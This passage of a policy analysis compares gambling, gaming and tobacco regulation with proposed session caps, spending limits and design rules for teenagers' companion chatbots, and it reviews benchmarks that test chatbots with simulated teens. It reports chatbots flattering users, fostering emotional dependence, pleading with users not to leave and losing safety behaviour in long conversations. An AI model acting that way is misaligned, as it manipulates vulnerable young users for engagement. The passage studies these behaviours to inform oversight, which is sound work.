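Limits are easier to evade when they apply to one company at a time. Belgium capped deposits at €200 a week per website, so a gambler using five websites could deposit €1,000 a week. Germany's limit of €1,000 a month covers all licensed operators together, according to *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*. Norway has less need for a shared limit because it has a state monopoly. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* reports that in a survey of 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers, very few had gambled elsewhere after reaching their limit, though a survey of a company's customers will miss those who left. Marionneau et al. (2025) reviewed limits across Europe and favour mandatory ones that apply across the whole market, with lower limits for young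 adults.

### Curfews and limits on playing time

From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred online game companies from serving under-16s between midnight and 6am. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used surveys of about 244,000 students to compare those aged 15 or under with older students, whom the ban did not cover. Younger students' internet use fell by 3.6 minutes a day relative to the older group's in 2012, and by 3.2 minutes in 2013. By 2014 the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The ban did not affect how long younger students slept or how many showed signs of internet addiction.

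The ban could have had a larger effect on a few students than these averages show. If 5% of under-16s had been playing for an hour after midnight and all of them stopped, average use would fall by only three minutes. But if the ban had worked, that reduction should have lasted, and the observed reduction faded within three years.

*Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight*, which used only the 2011 and 2012 surveys, was slightly more favourable. It linked the ban to an extra 1.5 minutes of sleep and a fall of 0.7 percentage points in the probability of internet addiction, but also to a rise of 1.6 points in the probability of being among the heaviest internet users. Both studies measured internet use in general. *A Study on the Effect of the Policy of Online Game Shutdown* looked at gaming itself and found no effect from either the ban or a separate scheme that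 let families ask game companies to block certain hours.

From November 2019, China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and barred them from playing between 10pm and 8am. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined seven billion hours of play recorded by Unity, a company whose software many developers use to build games. It defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days of the week. The share of accounts that played heavily in an average week rose from 0.77% in the 11 weeks before the rule to 0.88% in the 11 weeks after it. Heavy play rose by similar or greater amounts in many other countries, so the rule probably didn't cause the increase.

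The study is weaker evidence about minors than it first appears, because the data did not include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its Chinese games in September 2020. If minors held the same share of accounts in the Unity data and were as likely as adults to play heavily, ending all their heavy play would have cut the overall share of accounts with heavy play only from 0.77% to 0.72%. That share varied by more than this from week to week, so the study could barely have distinguished a complete success from a complete failure. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't examine minors separately, but still think an ineffective policy is the most plausible explanation.

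They had good reason to suspect evasion. A child could use a parent's account, connect through a virtual private network to appear to be abroad, or switch to a game from a small company that ignored the rule. Fewer people opened new accounts after the rule than before it, which is evidence against a rush to register false identities but not against children using a relative's existing account.

In September 2021 China cut minors' allowance to one hour, from 8pm to 9pm, on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. This reduced the legal maximum in an ordinary week from ten and a half hours to three. Zendle and colleagues again found no reduction in heavy play, with the same uncertainty about players' ages. But Tencent reported that minors' share of playing time had fallen to 0.7% that September. The company had also begun scanning the faces of some people who played on adult accounts at night.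 Tencent's figure is good evidence of compliance on accounts registered to minors, but it counts children on undetected adult accounts as adults.

### Is time the right thing to limit?

A time limit is useful only if longer use tends to be more harmful. A study of 703 American adults who played Nintendo Switch games found that how much they had played in the past two weeks did not predict their well-being. They were casual players, so the result may not apply to someone who plays all night. The trial by OpenAI and MIT linked heavier chatbot use to loneliness but could not show which caused the other.

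A time limit can miss harmful conversations and interrupt harmless ones, because the content of a conversation can matter far more than its length. In two minutes, a chatbot can tell a teenager how to hide an eating disorder. Another teenager might spend two hours writing a fantasy story with an AI character and come to no harm.

Time spent is a better guide to some harms than to others. A user who talks to a chatbot for an hour at 1am loses an hour of sleep, whatever the conversation is about. Long conversations can also weaken a chatbot's safety training. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that this can happen with ChatGPT, which might first suggest a helpline and, many messages later, give an answer it should have withheld. This is a reason to end long conversations and start new ones without the old text, even if the user's total time stays the same.

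### Session caps on chatbots

California's default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day resemble China's 2019 rule. Like Belgium's deposit limit, they apply to each company separately, so a teenager who used three companies' chatbots could legally spend six hours a day with them. A phone's operating system could count time across all of them, much as Germany's system adds up deposits, but it would need to recognise chatbots inside browsers and other apps, and it would miss time spent on a second device.

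Children who borrowed adult accounts to play games may do the same to use chatbots, and small companies may not check for this. Inspectors should therefore test small apps as well as the best-known ones. Otherwise, a cap could move the heaviest users to the companies with the fewest safeguards.

A time limit may also lead companies to train their chatbots to bring teenagers back every day, rather than to keep them talking for longer. Chai's experiments showed that different training rewards work best for these two goals. Ambrose gives the example of a companion that becomes "sad" or "emotionally distant" when a user fails to log in, and warns that rewards for time spent chatting may lead users to put off sleep. Colorado's HB 1263 bans giving users points or rewards at unpredictable intervals to encourage engagement. A session cap probably needs a similar rule alongside it, as well as limits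 on what the chatbot may say when time runs out, so that it can't end the session on a cliffhanger.

No one has published an evaluation of a session cap on a companion chatbot, not even of Character.AI's short-lived two-hour limit for minors. California's limits begin in July 2027, and researchers could ask companies for records of total use, late-night use and new accounts from before and after that date. They would also need to survey teenagers, because no company can see what its users do on another company's app.

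### Parental controls

Parental controls let each family choose its own limits. ITIF, the think tank that published Ambrose's article, asks for more customisable controls in *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025). A parent may know that a child is using a chatbot to practise Spanish, or has stopped seeing friends, but a uniform time limit can't take account of either.

But few parents use such controls. In January 2024, Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the US Senate that about 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat and about 400,000 of them had linked their accounts to its parental tools. That is 2%, not much higher than the share of gamblers who set their own limits. There appear to be no comparable public figures for companion apps.

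Controls also vary in how much they depend on the teenager's cooperation. In March 2025, Character.AI introduced a weekly report that shows parents how long their child spent on the platform and with which characters, but not the conversations. According to THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), the young user chooses whether to share it. This respects teenagers' privacy, but those with most to hide are probably the least likely to share the report. OpenAI's controls work through linked accounts. Axios' *AI companions* (2025) reported that a mother who tested them with her 15-year-old son found he could get round them by opening a new account with an older age.

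Even careful parents depend on information from the company. America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* (2026) describes a lawsuit involving a Texas family that had banned social media at home and set Apple's controls to block apps rated above 12+. Character.AI was rated 12+, so their 15-year-old could still download it.

California partly avoids the problem of low uptake by giving every minor default limits that only a linked parent can change. Children whose parents do nothing keep the limits, whereas on Snapchat they would go unsupervised. The defaults should particularly help children whose parents are too busy or too unfamiliar with the technology to adjust settings. But they also restrict teenagers who have a good reason for more time and can't ask a parent, such as a 17-year-old who talks to a chatbot about an abusive father.

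### Spending limits in companion apps

A spending limit doesn't require deciding how much conversation is too much. A teenager who reached it could keep chatting for free but could not buy more outfits, voices or in-app currency. China's 2019 rules included spending limits for games. Children under 8 could not pay at all, those aged 8 to 15 could spend up to 200 yuan (about $28) a month, and those aged 16 and 17 could spend up to 400 yuan. The limits applied separately to each company's games. Zendle and colleagues studied only playing time, so their results don't show whether the spending limits worked.

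The level of the limit matters most. If a companion subscription costs $10 to $20 a month, a limit of $200, like bwin's, would affect almost nobody. A limit of about $25 would allow one subscription but stop a child from spending much more. The law should set the limit in real money and count every purchase of in-app currency, because an app could otherwise sell "gems" in bundles whose price is hard to work out.

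App stores are well placed to enforce a spending limit across companies because they process many of the payments. Banks have a similar advantage in gambling. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Can spending limits in a banking app support safer gambling* (2023) reports that six in ten frequent online gamblers in the UK deposit from a single bank account, so one bank could limit their spending on several sites. A store's limit would not cover purchases on a company's own website, where the company would have to apply the limit itself. It also would not stop a child from using a parent's card on an adult account.

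A spending limit also gives the company less reason to steer a young user towards purchases, since she can buy little more once she reaches it. But it doesn't reduce the incentive to show her advertisements, and the company may show more of them to make up for lost revenue.

### Cutting off a user in crisis

An automatic time limit can cut off a young person who is asking for help. Under a one-hour limit, a boy who spends 55 minutes working up to telling a chatbot that he wants to die has five minutes left to talk about it. If the screen then locks, he may feel rejected, and nobody else knows what he has said. A game curfew carries much less of this risk because few people seek help from a game.

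A large platform could have many such cases. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal intent, excessive emotional attachment to the chatbot, or both, according to *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's policy changes to protect younger and vulnerable users*. If the same rate applied to teenagers, a limit that cut off a million of them in a week would cut off about 1,500 who show such signs. The number could be higher, because a limit mostly affects heavy users.

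The simplest remedy is to let the conversation continue whenever the chatbot detects a crisis. But teenagers would soon learn that mentioning suicide gets them more time, and some would say it without meaning it. A company that rewards long conversations might also, without intending to, train its chatbot to keep distressed users talking instead of directing them to someone who can help.

A better exception would replace the companion with a plain crisis mode when time runs out. Role-play and ordinary conversation would stop, but the user could still write, and the system would offer to connect them to a helpline by phone or text. The crisis mode would stay open until a person answered or the user left. Teenagers who only wanted more time with a character would gain little from triggering it. The company should also warn users ten minutes before every limit, so that they have time to raise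 anything important.

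## Rules on how the product is built

Design rules are legal requirements on how a product works. They affect people from the first minute of use, whereas caps on hours and spending leave the product unchanged and only stop people who reach the limit. The best-studied examples concern slot machines. A player can bet every second or two, the machine may play a tune for a "win" smaller than the stake, and nothing interrupts the game until the money runs out. Regulators have removed some of these features, hoping to make it easier for people to stop.

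### Norway's banknote ban

In 2001 Norway had about 19,000 slot machines, in places such as shopping centres, grocery stores and bus stations. The government wanted to give the state company Norsk Tipping a monopoly on them, and the private operators sued. While the case was still in the courts, the government banned the machines from taking banknotes, starting on 1 July 2006 (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*, 2021). Norway's largest coin is worth 20 kroner, so a player with a 500-kroner note now had to change it for at least 25 coins and feed them in one at a time.

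*Limited Cash Flow on Slot Machines* (Hansen and Rossow, 2010) compared school surveys from 2004, 2005 and 2006, each covering about 20,000 students aged 13 to 19. Gambling did not change significantly between the first two surveys. After the ban, students played slot machines 20% less often, and the share who played them frequently fell by 26%. The share with gambling problems, according to a standard questionnaire for adolescents, fell by 20%. These are relative changes, adjusted for other differences between the surveys.

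Students also gambled 10% less often overall, so they did not simply replace slot machines with other games. The heaviest gamblers seem to have cut back most. The review *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* describes a follow-up in which the share of students gambling at least 80 times a year fell about three times as much as the share gambling at least 20 times.

The flat period before the ban makes it less likely that gambling was already declining, but it lasted only a year, and the study had no comparison country. Engebø and colleagues suggest that the public debate about gambling addiction may itself have put people off the machines.

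*Gambling and gambling regulation in Norway* (Rossow, 2014) reports that adults' gambling problems did not change after the banknote ban. This is surprising, since adults are more likely than teenagers to carry large notes. Part of the explanation may be that small surveys can miss a real change. If 3% of people have a gambling problem and a rule cuts this by a fifth, the number falls from 600 to 480 in surveys of 20,000 people, which is very unlikely to be chance. In surveys of 3,000, it falls from 90 to 72, which could easily be chance. Rossow also notes that response rates in the adult surveys dropped sharply over the years.

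### After the machines disappeared

Norway removed its gambling machines in July 2007. Their replacements arrived mainly from 2009, and there were about a fifth as many. Players needed a personal card, which allowed Norsk Tipping, the state gambling company, to check ages and enforce a maximum loss. In *Increased accessibility leads to greater harm* (Wikström, 2017), Rossow says the new machines also had toned-down lights and sounds and did not pay winnings in cash.

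Engebø and colleagues surveyed people aged 15 and over by telephone. In the 2005–2007 surveys, an average of 18.7% had played slot machines in the past year, compared with 1.5% in the 2008–2013 surveys. The share who gambled on foreign websites rose only from 3.6% to 4.2%. Few people answered these surveys (about 10% of those sampled in 2010), but low response alone could hardly explain such a large fall in slot machine use. Calls to the national gambling helpline fell by 69% between 2005 and 2008, while the industry's revenue fell by 33%.

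Adults' gambling problems declined after the removal, but Rossow describes the findings for teenagers as mixed. Hansen's thesis, *Game over?*, found that teenagers gambled significantly less after the two reforms but that their gambling problems did not follow the same trend. It suggests that other changes in the gambling market also had an effect. Internet gambling was growing, and a student who gave up slot machines could still develop a problem with online poker.

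By 2015, Norwegian 16-year-olds had the lowest rate of slot gambling in the Nordic region, according to *Gambling among 16-year-olds and associated covariates*. But Norway had also raised its age limit for the machines from 16 to 18, so the low rate can't be credited to the machines' design alone. The player card made that limit easier to enforce, though *Prevalence and Correlates of Problem Gambling in a Representative Sample*, a study of Norwegian 17-year-olds, notes that some may use an adult's account.

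The people who sought treatment also changed. *After the Ban of Slot Machines in Norway* (2013) examined 99 patients at a clinic in Bergen. Those who came after the ban were younger, more often had jobs and families, and mostly gambled online or on sport. They also had more severe problems, including more suicidal thoughts and attempts. One of the researchers said in Science Norway's article *Online betting reawakens old gambling problems* that gambling had become a bigger problem than before.

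The patient records don't establish that. If the ban helped many people with milder slot machine problems, they would no longer need treatment, and the remaining patients would be worse off on average even if nobody's gambling had got worse. Online gambling was also already growing before the ban, according to Science Norway. Still, the reform did nothing to make the online games safer, and the share of Norwegian gamblers who played online rose from 26% in 2013 to 58% in 2019. The share of the population with moderate or severe gambling problems rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 4.5% in 2019, though the surveys used somewhat different methods.

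### Britain's slower online slots

Britain applied design rules to the online games themselves. From the end of October 2021, each spin of an online slot game had to last at least 2.5 seconds. The rules banned autoplay, which keeps the game going without any action from the player, along with features that speed up a spin or let someone play several slots on a split screen. They also banned celebrating a return smaller than the stake as a win, and required games to show how long the player had been playing and how much they had won or lost.

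A speed limit slows losses, as a stake cap does. Someone who bets £1 every 1.5 seconds makes 2,400 bets an hour and loses £120 if the game keeps 5% of stakes on average. With a minimum of 2.5 seconds a spin, the same player makes at most 1,440 bets and loses £72. The limit doesn't affect someone who already took three seconds over each spin.

The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023) compared the six months before the rules with the six months after, using data from some of the largest online operators. The table's figures for spins per session are the Commission's total spins divided by its total sessions.

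| Online slots | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |
| Share of sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Sessions longer than an hour, per month | about 2.5 million | about 2.7 million |
| Total spins | 35.6 billion | 36.5 billion |
| Spins per session | about 182 | about 155 |
| Share of spins staking more than £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
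| Share of accounts losing more than £1,000 in a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |

The Commission concluded that play had become less intense, and the fall in the share of long sessions supports this. But the number of long sessions rose by about 6%, because total sessions grew by 20%. A critic could cite that 6% rise just as accurately to argue that the rules had failed.

The share measures how likely a session is to run past an hour, while the number measures how many such sessions take place across the market. If slots were becoming more popular anyway, the number of long sessions might have grown even more without the rules. But the share can fall without anyone playing less. If a player splits one 80-minute session into two of 40 minutes, there are more sessions and fewer long ones, and the total time is the same.

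Time and losses per person would be a better measure. The Commission published monthly losses per account, which fell slightly among the accounts with the largest losses, but one person can have accounts with several companies. It did not publish playing time per person. An evaluation of a chatbot session cap could go wrong in the same way if it counted only long sessions.

Even the favourable changes are hard to attribute to the rules, because there was no control group, the pandemic had disrupted gambling, and many companies had already adopted some of the measures voluntarily. Some had introduced their own stake caps, which probably explains part of the fall in large bets. The data cover adults only. The Commission had worried that people would make up for slower games by betting more per spin or playing for longer, but it found no sign of either.

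The display of time and money had the least effect. In September 2021, before the rules, 76% of slot players said they were aware of how long they played, and in March 2022 it was 77%. For money, the figures were 86% and 84%. Awareness was already so high that a display could not have raised it much. Each round surveyed only about 300 people who had played slots in the past 12 months, so some answers in March may describe games from before the change. In the same surveys, the share who spent more time than they intended fell from 42% to 37%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

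### Cigarettes with almost no nicotine

Tobacco companies sold "low-yield" cigarettes for decades before regulators considered a nicotine limit. The yield is the amount of nicotine a smoking machine draws from a cigarette, and companies lowered it largely by putting small air holes in the filter. Smokers can make up for this by puffing harder or covering the holes with their fingers. Nakazawa, Shigeta and Ozasa tested the urine of 458 Japanese male smokers and found that low-yield brands did not reduce their nicotine intake as much as the packs implied (*Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake*, 2004).

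Very low nicotine cigarettes are different because the tobacco itself contains hardly any nicotine, so smokers get little more by puffing harder. In one trial, 840 American smokers used cigarettes with various nicotine levels for six weeks. Those given tobacco with 0.4 milligrams of nicotine per gram ended up smoking about 15 cigarettes a day, compared with 21 for those given 15.8 milligrams, about the level in ordinary brands. *A review of the evidence on cigarettes with reduced addictiveness potential* notes that the low-nicotine group was also more likely to try to quit afterwards.

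Three later trials recruited smokers who had psychiatric conditions or were socially disadvantaged, groups that find it especially hard to quit. *Changes in Cigarette Consumption With Reduced Nicotine Content Cigarettes Among Smokers* reports that they too became less dependent and smoked less, rather than more to compensate. The evidence on quitting for good is weaker. Most trials recruited people who weren't trying to quit, and many participants also smoked ordinary cigarettes, which were still on sale. A law limiting nicotine would remove those from legal shops, so the trials may underestimate its effect.

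In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed limiting nicotine in cigarettes to 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco. The average for most brands is 17.2 milligrams, according to CBS News, so the limit would cut nicotine by about 96%. The FDA's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (2025) also covers rolling tobacco, pipe tobacco and most cigars, because addicted smokers would otherwise switch to them. It leaves out waterpipe tobacco, partly because a waterpipe takes about an hour to smoke and is awkward to carry.

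The FDA's model predicts that the limit would keep about 48 million young people from taking up regular smoking by 2100, and that 12.9 million additional smokers, nearly half of the country's 28 million adult smokers, would quit cigarettes within a year. Only about 7% of American smokers now succeed in quitting each year, according to *Nicotine Intervention and Communication for Empowering Reduction (NICER)*. The forecast is very optimistic, even though the model counts people who switch entirely to products such as e-cigarettes as having quit. It relies partly on expert opinion that the FDA collected in 2015 and 2018.

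The prediction about young people matters most here and is the hardest to test. Researchers can't ethically give cigarettes to teenagers who don't smoke to see how many become addicted. They have to infer the effect from adult smokers, who become less dependent when they smoke cigarettes with very little nicotine. That inference is reasonable, but no country has tried the policy. New Zealand passed a similar limit in 2022 but repealed it in 2024, before it took effect.

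The American proposal may not get further either. The law forbids the FDA from reducing nicotine to zero, and tobacco companies argue that 0.7 milligrams amounts to that, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tobacco Industry Fights Biden’s Proposed Cigarette Nicotine Cut*. The public comment period ended in September 2025. The Food and Drug Law Institute points out that no law or court order requires the agency to finish the rule. Researchers were still urging it to do so in *Implementing a nicotine cap to make America Healthy Again*, published after the comment period closed.

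### Flavour bans

Flavours such as mango or mint make nicotine easier for a beginner to inhale. In 2009 the United States banned flavoured cigarettes but exempted menthol. Researchers using national surveys of adolescents linked the ban to a 17% relative fall in the probability of smoking cigarettes. But adolescents' use of menthol cigarettes, and of cigars and pipes, which could still be sold with flavours, rose by between a third and a half. Overall tobacco use fell by only about 6%.

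The same thing happened with e-cigarettes. In early 2020 the FDA began acting against flavours other than menthol and tobacco in e-cigarettes with prefilled pods, such as Juul, but largely left disposable ones alone. By 2022 disposables were the main type used by more than half of the school students who vaped. Vaping among high school students nevertheless fell from 27.5% in 2019 to 7.8% in 2024. The flavour policy may have contributed, as may school closures during the pandemic and the higher minimum age for buying tobacco.

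Several states went further and restricted flavours in all e-cigarettes. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, these laws reduced daily vaping by 3.6 percentage points and increased daily smoking by 2.2 points, relative to states without them. Smoking is far more dangerous than vaping, so the laws probably did this age group more harm than good. An analysis of retail sales estimated that stores sold 12 to 15 more cigarettes for each e-cigarette pod that people no longer bought.

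The evidence of switching is weaker for school students. One analysis of comprehensive state bans found signs that more students smoked, but smoking trends in those states already differed from trends elsewhere before the bans, so the comparison is unreliable. A widely cited study found that the odds of smoking among San Francisco high school students more than doubled, relative to other districts, after the city banned flavoured tobacco. Critics pointed out that the survey used to measure smoking after the ban took place in late 2018, before the city began enforcing it.

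American policy has since moved the other way. The FDA proposed bans on menthol cigarettes and flavoured cigars in 2022. It received 175,000 comments, and 97% of them were form letters opposing the menthol ban, according to The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026). Network for Public Health Law's *three federal tobacco regulatory measures up for change in 2025* reports that the Trump administration withdrew both proposals in January 2025. New guidance in 2026 lets companies sell flavoured e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches while their applications are pending. In Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Campaign For Tobacco Free Kids v. FDA Complaint* (2026), health groups suing the FDA argue that this is illegal.

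The FDA now hopes to protect teenagers with a different design feature, a lock built into some e-cigarettes that opens only for a verified adult. The acting head of the agency's tobacco centre called such locks "a potential game changer", according to Tobacco Reporter. The locks would let companies offer adults more flavours. But an adult can presumably unlock a device and hand it to a teenager, so the lock is more like an age check than a limit on nicotine.

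### What the effective rules have in common

The rules with the best results changed something an inspector could see or measure, such as a banknote slot, the seconds between spins or the milligrams of nicotine in a gram of tobacco. They applied to every user, so nobody had to identify the people at risk, and users didn't have to decide anything for them to work. British slot players had to wait 2.5 seconds whether or not they wanted to slow down, whereas a display of their losses helped only if they looked at it and chose to stop.

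This pattern comes from a handful of cases, and Norway's banknote ban is the only one with good evidence of a benefit to teenagers. Several rules with the same traits have failed. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* reports that South Australia reduced the number of gambling machines in its venues, a change that is easy to count, and gambling revenue rose. Most gamblers noticed that there were fewer machines, but only a minority said they gambled less. To work, a rule has to affect how people use the product. If a pub has 40 machines and never more than 25 players, removing eight makes no difference.

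Low-yield cigarettes failed for another reason. The yield on the pack was precise, but it was measured by a machine, and smokers could puff differently from the machine. Regulators therefore have to check that what they measure still matters once users adapt. The Gambling Commission did this after slowing the games, when it checked whether players were staking more or playing for longer.

A third weakness is that people can switch to a similar product that the rule doesn't cover, as happened with flavour bans. The FDA tried to prevent this by including cigars and pipe tobacco in its nicotine limit. Switching was less of a problem for Norway's banknote ban in 2006, when online gambling was still rare and people didn't gamble on their phones, so the same reform might achieve less today.

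These rules also depend on companies obeying them. Belgium banned loot boxes, which are as easy to count as banknote slots, but many games kept selling them. Anyone in a Norwegian grocery store could see whether the gambling machine still took banknotes. Checking thousands of games or the replies of a trained chatbot is much harder.

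## Turning design rules into tests for a trained chatbot

A slot machine's minimum spin length is set in its code, so an inspector can time a few spins and be confident that the next thousand will also meet the minimum. A chatbot's tendency to flatter comes from training rather than from a number an engineer enters, so it varies between replies and users and may change after the next update. An inspector can only estimate how often the chatbot flatters users.

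A law can restrict the training objective, meaning the signals that a company rewards. It can also restrict the chatbot's outputs, such as flattery, guilt-tripping or claims to have feelings, or the interface around the conversation, including notifications, memory and rewards for daily use.

### What the company rewards

To check whether a company followed a rule on training, an inspector would need the data behind the reward model, the weight given to each signal, the results of live experiments, and the emails in which managers chose which version to release. Small companies that make companion apps often build on another company's model and may not know what that company rewarded.

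Suppose a law banned companies from rewarding chatbots in training for session length, messages sent or return visits. A company could comply by training on thumbs-up ratings instead. *Position* (2026) argues that when ratings reward affirmation, models learn to support users by endorsing whatever they believe. The switch might even increase use. In Slingshot's simulations for its mental health chatbot, rewarding agreement raised predicted return visits nearly twice as much as rewarding return visits did.

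The company could also leave engagement out of training but use it to decide which model to release. If it trains ten versions on ratings and launches the one whose users return most often, it has selected for retention without rewarding it in training. A ban on training for engagement would therefore have to cover launch decisions too. But engineers have good reasons to watch usage, since a sudden fall may mean the app is crashing. The law would have to let them see the figure but not use it to choose a model, and a breach would be hard to prove.

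Flattery is also so widespread that one kind of reward is unlikely to be its only cause. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, and every model gave users more points in favour of their initial leaning than against it. Newer models were no worse than older ones.

The engagement provision that legislators dropped from California's SB 243 did not address how chatbots are trained. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". An inspector could look for such encouragement in conversations, but a maths tutor that suggests one more exercise also encourages usage.

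A narrow ban on training chatbots on minors' session lengths, message counts and return visits would still be worthwhile. It would remove the most direct incentive, and a company that broke it would leave evidence in its code. It would not guarantee a less manipulative chatbot, so the regulator would also have to test the chatbot's replies.

### What the chatbot writes

A rule on a chatbot's outputs applies whatever caused the behaviour, and an inspector can check compliance without the company's records. The line between following and breaking the rule is clearer for some behaviours than for others.

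People can recognise manipulative goodbyes fairly consistently. In the farewell study, the two coders' agreement on each app was at least 0.91, where 1 is perfect. However, De Freitas and colleagues had devised the categories, and outsiders might agree less. Claims of feeling are harder to identify. "I get lonely when you're away" is plainly one, but "I'd love to hear about it" may be ordinary politeness. A strict grader and a lenient one could therefore report very different rates for the same chatbot.

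Flattery is the least clear of all. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three measures of sycophancy: whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, whether it echoes the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image too much. A chatbot could do well on the first and badly on the third. Phrasing the same input as a question instead of a statement can also change the score substantially, according to research cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026). Because some agreement is deserved, one test described in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels each of the user's claims for whether it is valid, how much is at stake and how open it is to debate.

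An inspector could measure flattery more easily by submitting the same short story to the chatbot many times, half the time as a child's own work and half the time as a stranger's. If the chatbot gives the child 8 out of 10 on average and the stranger 6, the quality of the story can't explain the gap. Some kindness to a young writer is reasonable, so the regulator would still have to decide how large a gap to allow.

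Companies can also replace a banned phrase with another that has the same effect. A character that may not say "I'll miss you" can say "the room feels so quiet when you go". A legislature could prevent this by limiting the reply to a goodbye to an acknowledgement, plus safety information if the user seems to be at risk, with no question and no new topic. That would also exclude hints that there is one more thing to say.

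### What surrounds the conversation

Interface rules are the most similar to the slot machine's timer because an inspector can test them directly. The inspector can register as a 15-year-old, check that notifications are off, and see whether the chat stops after an hour.

The audit by Rauh and colleagues shows how much outsiders can learn this way. They began with more than 130 companion apps and chose the five with the most users among those built around simulated relationships. In November 2025 a researcher followed a script on each app, creating an account and a character, exploring the free features, then subscribing and cancelling. The script also had the researcher leave the app for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what it sent. Two researchers independently annotated the recordings of the later stages.

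Of their 575 annotations, 276 recorded dark patterns, meaning designs that steer users in ways that benefit the company at the users' expense. A typical example was a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny cross for declining. Three apps gave users in-app currency for opening the app each day, and two gave it for turning on notifications. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and users had to find at least four settings on two screens to stop them.

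The researchers also told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!", while HiWaifu's was mildly reproachful but walked away. These were single messages, so they show what a new user can encounter but not how often.

Even here, some judgement remains. Annotators disagreed on 6% of observations on average, and on 12% in an open-ended category that included a character's thanks for a purchase.

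Memory is harder to inspect than notifications. An inspector can mention her dog's name on Monday and ask for it on Tuesday, but a chatbot that fails this test may still be using a stored profile in which she is marked as lonely. To find out, she would have to compare accounts with different histories or examine the company's database. California's default ban on memory for minors also has an exception for information needed to "enable user preferences", according to the enacted text on GovBuddy. A company might stretch that exception to cover a user's preference for pet names such as "darling".

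When a law bans a feature, the company can move its function into the conversation. If daily rewards are banned, for example, a character can say "come back tomorrow and I'll tell you how it ended". Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 cases in which an app presented a character as humanlike. The presentation came from the interface in 67 cases and from the generated text in 84, and they couldn't tell in the other 20. Interface rules are the easiest to enforce, but the law also needs rules for the generated text.

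### Tests with simulated teenagers

Researchers can now test more chatbot replies than any team of human inspectors could, by having one language model play the user and another grade the replies. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this method to run 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and the researchers split each into versions in which the simulated teenager revealed more or less, accepted or declined help, or pushed back when the chatbot refused something. They ran every version with and without an added instruction telling the chatbot that the user was 13 to 17 and that it should put safety first and avoid emotional dependence.

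The overall failure rate was 43.3% without the instruction and 24.9% with it, though some behaviours improved far more than others. A chatbot was counted as failing a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario, so these rates are higher than the share of conversations that contained a failure.

| Type of failure | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 54% | 15% |
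| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Response to self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

Adding an instruction takes almost no effort, so a company has little excuse for leaving it out of a product for teenagers. But many of the improved replies on emotional dependence were only partly adequate. The share that fully met the standard rose from about 4% to about 18%.

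Without the instruction, the failure rate on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points when the simulated teenager declined outside help. An inspector who tested only with simulated teenagers who accept help would miss many of these failures.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 48,540 conversations, with matching versions for teenagers and adults. The models avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the relevant tests. But the researchers had instructed the simulated users to provoke a failure, and reviewers judged the pressure significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they checked. The results therefore show how the models behave under pressure, not how often they fail in ordinary use.

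Two other benchmarks look more closely at flattery and attachment. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated users to press eight current models for agreement or praise over five messages. The models gave in to some degree in 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of scenarios. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) sent 368 emotionally charged prompts to four older models, whose replies encouraged companionship much more often than they set boundaries.

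Gemini 3.8 Flash also had the highest failure rate in SAFE-Teen without the added instruction, so the tests may be measuring something in common. However, these benchmarks mostly test general models. A companion app adds its own persona, memory and further training, so a regulator would have to test the app itself.

### How reliable the automated graders are

In SAFE-Teen, the grading model matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of judgements, but most of these judgements were only about whether a criterion applied to the conversation. On the 58 about the quality of a reply, agreement was 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. In ImpactBench, most experts agreed with the grader in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. When the grader assessed the same 240 conversations three times, its verdict changed at least once for 17.5% of them.

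Human raters are not much more consistent. Pulipaka and colleagues found that their grader's agreement with human labels on sycophancy was 0.63 on conversations set aside for the final check, while human raters' agreement with one another was 0.60 on an earlier set. Much of the uncertainty seems to come from the concept of sycophancy. Graders like these are good enough to compare chatbots, but not to prove a single violation that carries a $25,000 penalty.

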